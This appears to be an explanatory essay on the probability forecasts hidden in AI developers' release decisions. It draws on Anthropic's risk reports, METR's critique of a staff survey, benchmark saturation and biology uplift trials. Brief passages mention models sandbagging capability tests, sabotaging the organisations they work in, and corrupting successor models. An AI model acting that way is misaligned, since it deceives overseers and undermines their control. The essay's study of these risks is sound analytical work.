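# Making the Hidden Forecasts in AI Model Release Decisions Explicit

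## What a release decision assumes about the future

When a company decides whether to release a large AI model it has developed, nobody yet knows what people will do with it. The decision therefore depends on forecasts of how capable the model will prove once many people have used it, how much it would help someone who wants to do harm, how quickly the company would notice a failed safeguard, and what rival companies are about to release anyway. Leading developers publish their reasoning, but they usually state these forecasts in words like "low" or "unlikely", and they leave some out. A hidden forecast is one that a decision depends on but that the developer's documents do not state as a probability.

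Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contains several forecasts. It assessed the catastrophic risks from all of the company's systems, the most capable of which was then Claude Opus 4.6, and rated four threats.

| Threat | Anthropic's main grounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A model working inside a powerful organisation sabotages its systems or decisions | No dangerous, consistent goals found in the model; internal monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
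| AI automates research and development, with destabilising speed | Opus 4.6 is far from automating the work fully | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous answers; vetting of users exempt from the filters; a search for ways around them | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons | The model's limited capabilities | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

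Anthropic then concluded that its development and deployment of AI to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that staying among the leading developers lets it provide benefits such as discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, tools for scientists and safety techniques that others can copy. It conceded that it may also be speeding up its competitors, an effect it found hard to analyse. It did not add up the benefits, and none of the four verdicts includes a number.

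Anyone who says an activity passes a cost-benefit test has taken a position on how large its costs and benefits are. In an appendix on how it chooses threats to study, Anthropic describes the costs as "expected" damages, meaning the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all the harms. The company sometimes makes rough estimates of this sum and sometimes reasons informally.

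Informal reasoning can obscure large differences in risk, because plenty of people would call both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance "very low". The pandemic losses that Anthropic cites include an estimate of about $16 trillion for the harm COVID-19 did to the United States. If an attack with an AI model's help could do damage on that scale, a chance of one in a thousand would mean an expected loss of $16 billion, and a chance of one in a million would mean an expected loss of $16 million.

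Changes of verdict are just as hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". That could mean the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its filters.

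### Three decisions and the documents behind them

Decisions to deploy a model, train a larger one, or publish a model's weights depend on forecasts like these.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. The users may all be employees. Axios described a "Model 2" that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and data generation, although the company had no plans to release it. When the public gets access, the decision can depend heavily on safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every step. OpenAI planned to release the model with stronger safeguards, which makes sense only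 if one expects those safeguards to work.

A developer deciding whether to train a larger model has less evidence, because the model does not exist yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks.

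A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it. Buhl and colleagues count publishing weights as a form of deployment, but it deserves separate treatment because the developer cannot take the weights back.

A release document is any text that a developer publishes to justify one of these decisions. A system card accompanies each new model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report covers a company's models and safeguards together and comes out periodically, every three to six months in Anthropic's case. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count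 eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar policies. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting.

The rules for these documents tend to require reasons rather than numbers. Anthropic commits to publishing a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks, but does not require it to include a probability. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), citing the European Commission, notes that some regulators also want companies to explain in their model reports why they went ahead. Buhl and colleagues give a numerical threshold in their sample safety case, which defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an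 event with 1,000 or more deaths. The figure is purely illustrative, but a reader can dispute a specific number more easily than a phrase like "very low".

### The probability that a release implies

Even a developer that states no probability puts a ceiling on the one it can consistently hold. Let *B* be the net benefit of releasing a model, after ordinary costs, and let *H* be the size of the loss if a catastrophe follows. Suppose the chance of that loss is *q₀* if the developer holds the model back and *q₁* if it releases it. The release then raises the chance by *p* = *q₁* − *q₀*, and it changes the expected outcome by

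*B* − *pH*.

This is positive only if

*p* < *B*/*H*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *B* = $2 billion and *H* = $100 billion. The ceiling is then 2/100, or 2%. At *p* = 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the release produces a net gain of $1 billion, while at 3% it produces a net loss of $1 billion. A developer that releases this model and claims that society gains from it is committed to the view that the release adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, even if it never writes that figure down. If *H* is $16 trillion instead, the ceiling drops to one in 8,000.

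When a release poses several threats, their expected losses add up, but its benefit counts only once. Suppose that a release adds a 0.8% chance of a $100 billion loss through each of four threats. Each threat passes the 2% test on its own, but together they have an expected cost of $3.2 billion against a benefit of $2 billion, so the release fails a cost-benefit test. Rating each threat "low" therefore does not by itself establish that the release as a whole passes.

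*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this type of calculation to cyberattacks. It separates the harm that would occur anyway from the harm that AI adds, then compares forms of access by how much each reduces exposure. With inputs as of June 2026, the estimated harm from public access to the most advanced models is above the proposed acceptable range, and only limiting use to the company itself brings it clearly below. The inputs are placeholders meant to be replaced with historical and audited data, so the result is weak evidence about any actual model, but critics can see which inputs to dispute.

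### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality treats society as a single person who collects the benefit and suffers the loss. A developer receives only part of the benefit and bears only part of the loss, so a release can be a good bet for the company even if it is a terrible one for everyone else. If, in the invented example, $1 billion of the benefit goes to the company and a disaster could cost it at most $5 billion, because a bankrupt firm pays no more, the company's ceiling is 1/5, or 20%, which is ten times the ceiling for society.

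Competition adds to the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies racing for a prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In its baseline scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the companies go at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These percentages are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not evidence of the real odds.

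The formula also leaves out risk aversion. It treats a 2% chance of losing $100 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $2 billion, yet people routinely pay insurers more than their expected loss to avoid a gamble. A cautious society would set its ceiling below *B*/*H*. For the very worst outcomes, the formula stops working. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. *B*/*H* would then be zero, and no benefit could justify any release. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs either a finite value for *H* or a fixed limit on the probability, like the one in ten million in the sample safety case.

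The formula also compares releasing now with never releasing, but the developer can usually wait or release to fewer people first. Suppose *p* is 1.5% today, but three months of further work would lower it to 0.5% and reduce the benefit by $0.2 billion. Releasing now passes the test with an expected gain of $0.5 billion, but waiting raises the expected gain to $1.3 billion.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats this choice as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which the developer can release a model to both or give it to the defender first and leave the attacker one generation behind. Across five models from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, early access for defenders was the best option in 80% to 95% of simulations with varying inputs. The result depends on the payoffs built into the game, but even without the simulation, passing the test does not make an immediate release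 the best option.

### The forecasts inside *p*

Nobody estimates *p* in one go. It is built out of narrower forecasts, and the February report has examples of each.

The first assumption in a release decision is about the model's capability ceiling, the most it can do once users have had time to get the best out of it. The risk depends on this ceiling, but tests before release show only what the model did for the testers. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of being made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of better tooling. None of them thought so. This forecast includes a deadline and a probability, which four verdicts in the same document lack.

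A release decision also assumes some level of uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with existing tools. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not easily infer from strong test results how much Claude would help a real attacker over months of work.

Relying on safeguards requires forecasts of how often they will fail and of the detection lag, the time between the start of a failure or misuse and its discovery. The February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons depended on both.

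Other developers' releases matter because *p* measures only the added chance of harm, or marginal risk. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is about to appear elsewhere, holding this one back prevents little harm. This argument is legitimate, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to release. Anthropic requires its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to approve a risk report in which marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework that considers only "net new" outcomes, meaning outcomes nobody can currently cause with existing tools. Using current tools as the baseline involves an implicit forecast, because a model stays in use for months or years while other tools keep improving.

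### Stating and scoring a probability

A probability in a release decision is a degree of belief, because no one can release the same model a thousand times and count how often disaster follows. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance would be equally willing to bet on that event or on drawing a marked ball from an urn where two of the hundred balls are marked, if the prize were the same. Two reasonable people can hold different degrees of belief on the same evidence.

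They can still all start from the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If 3 of 60 earlier releases had a serious safeguard failure within six months (again invented numbers), 5% is a sensible first estimate for the next one. The forecaster then adjusts for whatever is different this time. Anthropic notes that terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties. People disagree about how much AI makes that record a poor guide to future attacks.

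A credible interval expresses how unsure the forecaster is. Someone whose 90% credible interval for a quantity runs from 10 to 40 believes there is a 90% chance that the true value lies in that range. Uncertainty about *p* can change a release decision, which matters for a verdict like "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The most likely value is far below the 2% ceiling, but the expected loss depends on the average, which is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%, so the release fails to meet the ceiling.

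Whether someone's probabilities deserve trust is partly an empirical matter. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about one in five happen. Calibration alone is a low bar, since a forecaster can reach it by repeating the base rate every time. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate the events that happen from those that do not. For *N* forecasts it is

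Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *fᵢ* is the stated probability of event *i* and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Forecasts of 10%, 20% and 70%, where only the last event occurs, give squared errors of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 and a score of about 0.047. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.

The squared-error score is poorly suited to forecasts of catastrophes. If one developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.01%, and no disaster comes, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, a difference that would be negligible in any average. Yet the first probability is a hundred times the second, which could easily reverse a release decision. Narrower forecasts are far easier to score, such as whether a model will pass a given test within three months, or whether outsiders will get around a filter before the company notices.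 The outcomes are known fairly soon, and a developer could make dozens of such forecasts in a year.

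## How capable the model will turn out to be

To estimate a model's capability ceiling before release, a developer has to go beyond its own test results. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in pre-release tests and what people can later get it to do. A claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous therefore depends on something like this:

measured capability + elicitation gap < dangerous capability.

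Nobody has a single scale on which to calculate this sum, but it shows which part is guesswork. Developers can measure the first term, and they choose the third when they set a threshold, but they have to predict the second.

### Why tests understate a model

Elicitation means getting a model to do its best, for example by writing better instructions, connecting it to tools, allowing it several attempts or training it further on the task. Small changes can matter a great deal. Buntz (2026), in *Research & Development World*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, when run with the standard testing software. It scored almost 100% with an adapter, which is custom software that links the model to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher score as 99.9%. Anyone who had run only the standard test would have underestimated the model's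 score by about 37 percentage points.

Even if the adapter contributed to the result, that matters much less for a risk assessment than for a leaderboard, because a determined attacker can write adapters too.

Tools built around a model have a similar effect. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. AgentWiki reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on it alone, while Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", a system that coordinates AI agents on research problems, scored 48%. Extra attempts also help. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. The total is the more relevant figure for an attacker who needs only one success and can recognise it.

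Further training after release can widen the gap again. Customers can fine-tune some models through the developer's products, thieves can fine-tune a stolen copy, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. A model might also deliberately underperform in tests, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic said in its February report that a warning sign of sandbagging is when a model's scores on potentially risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly decline for no clear benign reason.

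### What a safety margin predicts

Since developers cannot measure future elicitation, some leave a margin between the test result and the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible enhancements. It also required a full new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation. A fourfold increase in effective compute means that the older model would have needed four times as much computing power in training to perform as well as the new one. Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning and elicitation because it had no more precise way to measure the improvement.

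The February 2026 risk report used margins for a different purpose. It listed conditions under which its argument about sabotage might stop applying to newer models.

| Margin | What happens beyond it | The forecast it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 4× effective compute (2025 policy) | Full reassessment | A smaller gain will not carry a model from safely below a threshold to above it |
| Six months of fine-tuning and elicitation (2025 policy) | Full reassessment | Half a year of better techniques will not do so either |
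| 5× the reinforcement learning, or pretraining gains worth 5× the compute (February 2026) | The sabotage argument may no longer hold | Models change gradually enough below this size for the old argument to carry over |
| Better reasoning, worth three months of early-2025 progress (February 2026) | The sabotage argument may no longer hold | An audit that works on Opus 4.6 also works on a slightly better model |

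Each entry in the right-hand column could have had a probability beside it. A fourfold margin might correspond to a 1% or a 20% chance of crossing a threshold unnoticed, and readers of the policy cannot tell which Anthropic had in mind.

A margin in calendar time also implies a forecast of how fast progress will be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives an example in which ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by nine in a year. At that speed a fourfold gain takes between seven and eight months, so testing every six months would catch it in time. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. A fourfold gain would then take less than four months, and six months would bring a ninefold gain. The 2025 policy's six months applied to fine-tuning and tools, where nobody has a comparable figure,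 but that margin also relied on a forecast of the speed of progress.

The 2025 policy required staff to estimate informally how far elicitation techniques would improve before the next round of testing, and how the model would then perform on the same tasks. In a footnote, Anthropic said that it aimed to improve these forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments". This suggests that the forecasts were not yet reliable enough for that purpose, but anyone who decides to release a model between two rounds of tests has to rely on one anyway.

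In version 3.4, the company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks for strong arguments instead. This avoids false precision about test scores, but it leaves more of the forecast to whoever writes the argument.

### When tests stop registering gains

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. After that, the test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

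FrontierMath Tier 4 went from very hard to saturated in about a year. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems per run, for a score of 13%. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who saw GPT-5 Pro's result and assumed that models would remain poor at research-level mathematics for two years would have been wrong well before then.

Forecasters thought this result was unlikely even a few months before it happened. In May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a best score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and a 57% chance to a score between 60% and 80%. The squared error for the 4% forecast is (0.04 − 1)² ≈ 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. A single miss does not show that the traders were badly calibrated, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, but a safety margin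 that depended on this forecast would have failed.

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one of Anthropic's internal suites of research ability tests. On a second suite, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The suite's designer had set the 0.6 threshold by judgement, so crossing it did not prove that the model could do the job, but Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule that out.

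Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes CoBench, a harder test that Anthropic built next. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would represent a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%.

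The scale is hard to interpret, so this gap of 22 points may not be a comfortable one. Anthropic removed the tasks that Mythos Preview already did reliably, so 62.8% is Model 2's score on the remaining tasks, not the share of all Anthropic's research problems it can diagnose. The 85% threshold is another judgement. A broader capability index put Model 2 only about one month of progress ahead, a much smaller step than on CoBench, although thezvi suspects that the index underrates a model built for internal work. A forecast of when models will reach 85% depends heavily on which of these measures the forecaster trusts.

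### The staff survey behind a "very low" verdict

In February, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 posed a "very low" risk through automated research. Its tests were saturating, so it relied mainly on a staff survey. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

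Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research as a whole because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development and energy. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

The survey's 16 respondents had to judge whether better tools could soon turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", didn't distinguish a 45% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

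Suppose, for illustration, that a model with this ability would carry a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. If the probability that Opus 4.6 has the ability could be as high as 50%, the risk could be as high as 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%, or one in 200. The ceiling for a $16 trillion loss against a $2 billion benefit was one in 8,000, so the survey could not show that the release met it. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage. If every respondent had chosen "<1%" and been right, the risk would have been below one in 10,000, which meets the ceiling.

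METR also found problems with how Anthropic had collected the answers. Five of the 16 people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Anthropic said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the results. One of the five never directly answered the question again. METR therefore objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, because only 15 had said they didn't believe it.

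The wording may have pushed answers the same way. The survey's title named the capability level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Some respondents had used earlier versions of the model rather than the final one. METR's trials of how AI affects developers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately, especially for a model they have barely used. Sixteen is a small sample, but a larger one would not make the answers reliable, because colleagues who use the same tools and hear the same opinions can all make the same mistake.

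Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. METR noted that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. Models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic gave no probability for that. It also gave no probability that some other field would become automatable before AI research, although METR thought its assumption about the order was likely correct. The total risk includes all of these routes:

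*P*(catastrophe) ≈ *P*(full automation) × *h*₁ + *P*(acceleration without full automation) × *h*₂ + *P*(another field first) × *h*₃,

where each *h* is the chance of catastrophe if that route opens up, and the routes do not overlap. The survey put a loose upper limit on part of the first term and said nothing about the rest.

METR accepted the verdict anyway because of evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field. That is good evidence, but months of public use cannot justify a decision to release a model, because they come after the decision. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's publication but did not use it, and it made no redactions.

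Survey respondents also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so the typical respondent felt twice as productive. Anthropic warns in its current policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Experiments still need computing power, for instance. In its August report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. It had less confidence in this judgement than before, partly because its most concrete tests were saturating.

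### Whether to train the next model

For a model that does not exist yet, the developer has to forecast the measured capability as well as the elicitation gap. The usual method is to extend a trend. In February, Anthropic estimated with low confidence that its models had been improving at a fairly steady exponential rate for about a year. According to thezvi's account of the August report, Mythos Preview's capabilities were several months ahead of the trend line. METR noted in its April review that its conclusions did not apply to Mythos Preview, so the February argument about Opus 4.6 covered Anthropic's most capable model for only a couple of months.

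Anthropic's current threshold for automated research includes a forecast in its definition. The company will treat the threshold as met if it can "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress and AI is a plausible cause. To apply this test, it has to estimate the normal rate, meaning how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. That disputed estimate could determine whether the strictest precautions apply. Suppose effective compute grows 40-fold in a year. Progress is then log 40 / log 9 ≈ 1.7 times normal if the normal rate is ninefold, which is below the threshold, but about 2.1 times normal if the normal rate is sixfold, which is above it.

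Assessing the risk of existing models does not settle whether to build the next one. Anthropic's August rating of "low" for misalignment covers only models that already exist, including Model 2. For that rating, Anthropic considered how a misaligned model might corrupt its successors, but did not estimate how risky those successors will be for other reasons. Thezvi wanted the company to add such projections. He also notes that its review before staff start using a new model is short and relies mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of that model.

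A month later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that sounded very different. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems and was not clearly on track to get one. In Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he still describes existing models as low risk and says he is concerned about future systems that could improve themselves.

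The two statements are compatible because they cover different models over different periods. Suppose a company builds ten generations of models in a decade. The first has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an extinction, and the chance doubles with each generation. The tenth then has a chance of about 5%, and the total over the decade is about 10%. Reports that called the risk from each of the first few models low would be accurate, even though the decade as a whole was very dangerous. These figures are invented, and Hubinger's estimate covers all AI developers rather than one.

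When a developer decides whether to keep scaling up, the relevant probability of harm includes harm from later models that the current one makes possible or brings forward. The developer could reasonably reply that it can stop when a future model looks too dangerous, but that reply depends on two more forecasts: that tests will reveal the danger in time, and that the company will stop while its rivals continue.

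X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reports that Jack Clark put the probability of fully autonomous AI research by the end of 2028 above 60%. Anthropic's February report said the company had no consensus on how likely automated research was to cause major, lasting changes in the global balance of power, but called such changes "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly everything that human researchers do. If "plausible" meant 5%, Clark's estimate would imply at least a 3% chance of such changes from automation by the end of 2028 alone. Anthropic could still publish numbers when its staff disagree, by giving the range of their estimates.

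### How earlier capability forecasts turned out

Developers have made a few capability forecasts, but they are hard to score. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, its term for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The following month it treated its new ChatGPT agent as High. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the definition. The warning gave the company time to prepare safeguards, but it had no probability or deadline. OpenAI also decided for itself whether the forecast had come true, without needing to show that the model had the predicted capability.

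The forecast in Anthropic's survey had a deadline of about May 2026. METR's April review suggests that those who answered "unlikely" were right about Opus 4.6. We can't tell much from this about their calibration, because both a confident forecaster and an unsure one could have answered "<50%". Anthropic also predicted that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous". That forecast held up well. By August, according to thezvi, substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were starting to say that the company could potentially replace junior employees with AI within several months.

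## How much the model would help someone do harm

A model that answers virology questions as well as a specialist could help cause an epidemic only if several things happen. Someone has to want to cause one, get useful answers from the model, apply them in a laboratory and avoid getting caught, and then the virus has to spread. A forecast of the added risk needs a probability for each of these steps, but a test score is evidence about only one or two of them.

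For a group of *N* people, such as everyone with a science degree, the annual probability of a catastrophe is roughly

*N* × *a* × *s* × *e*,

where *a* is the share of the group who attempt an attack in a given year, *s* is the chance that an attempt ends in the release of a working weapon, and *e* is the chance that a release becomes a catastrophe. Uplift is an increase in *s*. But people who expect to succeed are also more likely to try, so a model can raise *a* as well. If it triples *s* and doubles *a*, the risk rises sixfold, and an experiment that measures only skill will miss the doubling.

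### What a threshold of 2.8 assumes

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial of planning, one part of *s*, in which participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4. Calculated from unrounded scores, the ratio to the internet-only score was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic's threshold for this ratio was 2.8.

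Opus 4 stayed below the threshold, but Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the uplift Anthropic measured contributed to its decision to put the model under stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied lighter safeguards to Sonnet 4.

A small change in one group's score can reverse a decision based on a ratio. If the internet-only group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of 2.86, which is over the 2.8 threshold. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier uplift studies with only eight to ten participants, and in groups of that size a three-point difference can easily be luck. The ratio also has a maximum, because nobody can score more than 100%. If the internet-only group scores more than 36%, no model can reach 2.8.

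Treating 2.8 as a limit on risk requires a forecast of how planning scores translate into attacks. If the annual risk rises in proportion to the score, a ratio of 2.8 adds 0.018 percentage points to a baseline risk of 0.01%, but 0.27 points to a baseline of 0.15%. The threshold therefore depends on a baseline probability, a view of how much added risk is acceptable, and the assumption of proportionality. Risk could rise less than proportionally if most attackers fail in the laboratory despite better plans, or more if AI helps them there too.

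Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. It already applied its stricter safeguards to that model, so a higher ratio would not have changed which safeguards it used. But a higher ratio would have raised the harm to expect if those safeguards failed, and the filters turned out to have an eleven-month gap.

### Trials with novices

Two studies from 2026 measured uplift on a larger scale, and their results look contradictory.

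Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it, while 47 people with a technical background mostly did one coding task each, either with AI or without it. Accuracy with AI was 4.16 times as high as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with AI.

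Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do biology work in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got the equipment and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

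Three of the tasks formed the core of the work. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet-only group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI being anything from a serious hindrance to a substantial help.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore looked for help short of full completion and found some. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical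 model that pooled all the tasks. The estimated ratio for a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

| Study | What participants did | Result with AI divided by result without |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Wrote plans | 2.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 |
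| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | Completed a typical laboratory task | 1.42 |

All three studies included Claude Opus 4 and used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain the spread in their results. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when a model's answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. The models often recommended the wrong materials for the task that depended most on picking the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones.

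Active Site, the nonprofit behind the laboratory trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for the summer of 2025, but the result is weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026 and about users with another year of practice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

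Parry, Williams and colleagues used the trial to test how well experts could predict its results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Before the results came out, they asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), to forecast them.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
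| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

Although the virologists knew the work best, their forecasts were the least accurate. There were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups could be chance, but all three groups expected AI to help much more than it did. A developer that asks a few virologists how dangerous its model is should consider that they may overestimate the danger.

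### From a trial to an annual probability

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the nonprofit GovAI, Righetti (2025) worked out what it would mean if a future trial found a large effect. He considered the threat of a group of at most five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months, and that it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts judges satisfactory.

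Righetti multiplies six parameters. Where two figures appear below, the second applies in the AI scenario, before any safeguards.

| Parameter | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would also succeed under real-world conditions | 65% | 26% | 26% |
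| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

There is less evidence for the estimates towards the middle of the table. Righetti could base the number of people on American degree statistics, which he scaled up to the world, and the number of deaths on data from centuries of natural epidemics.

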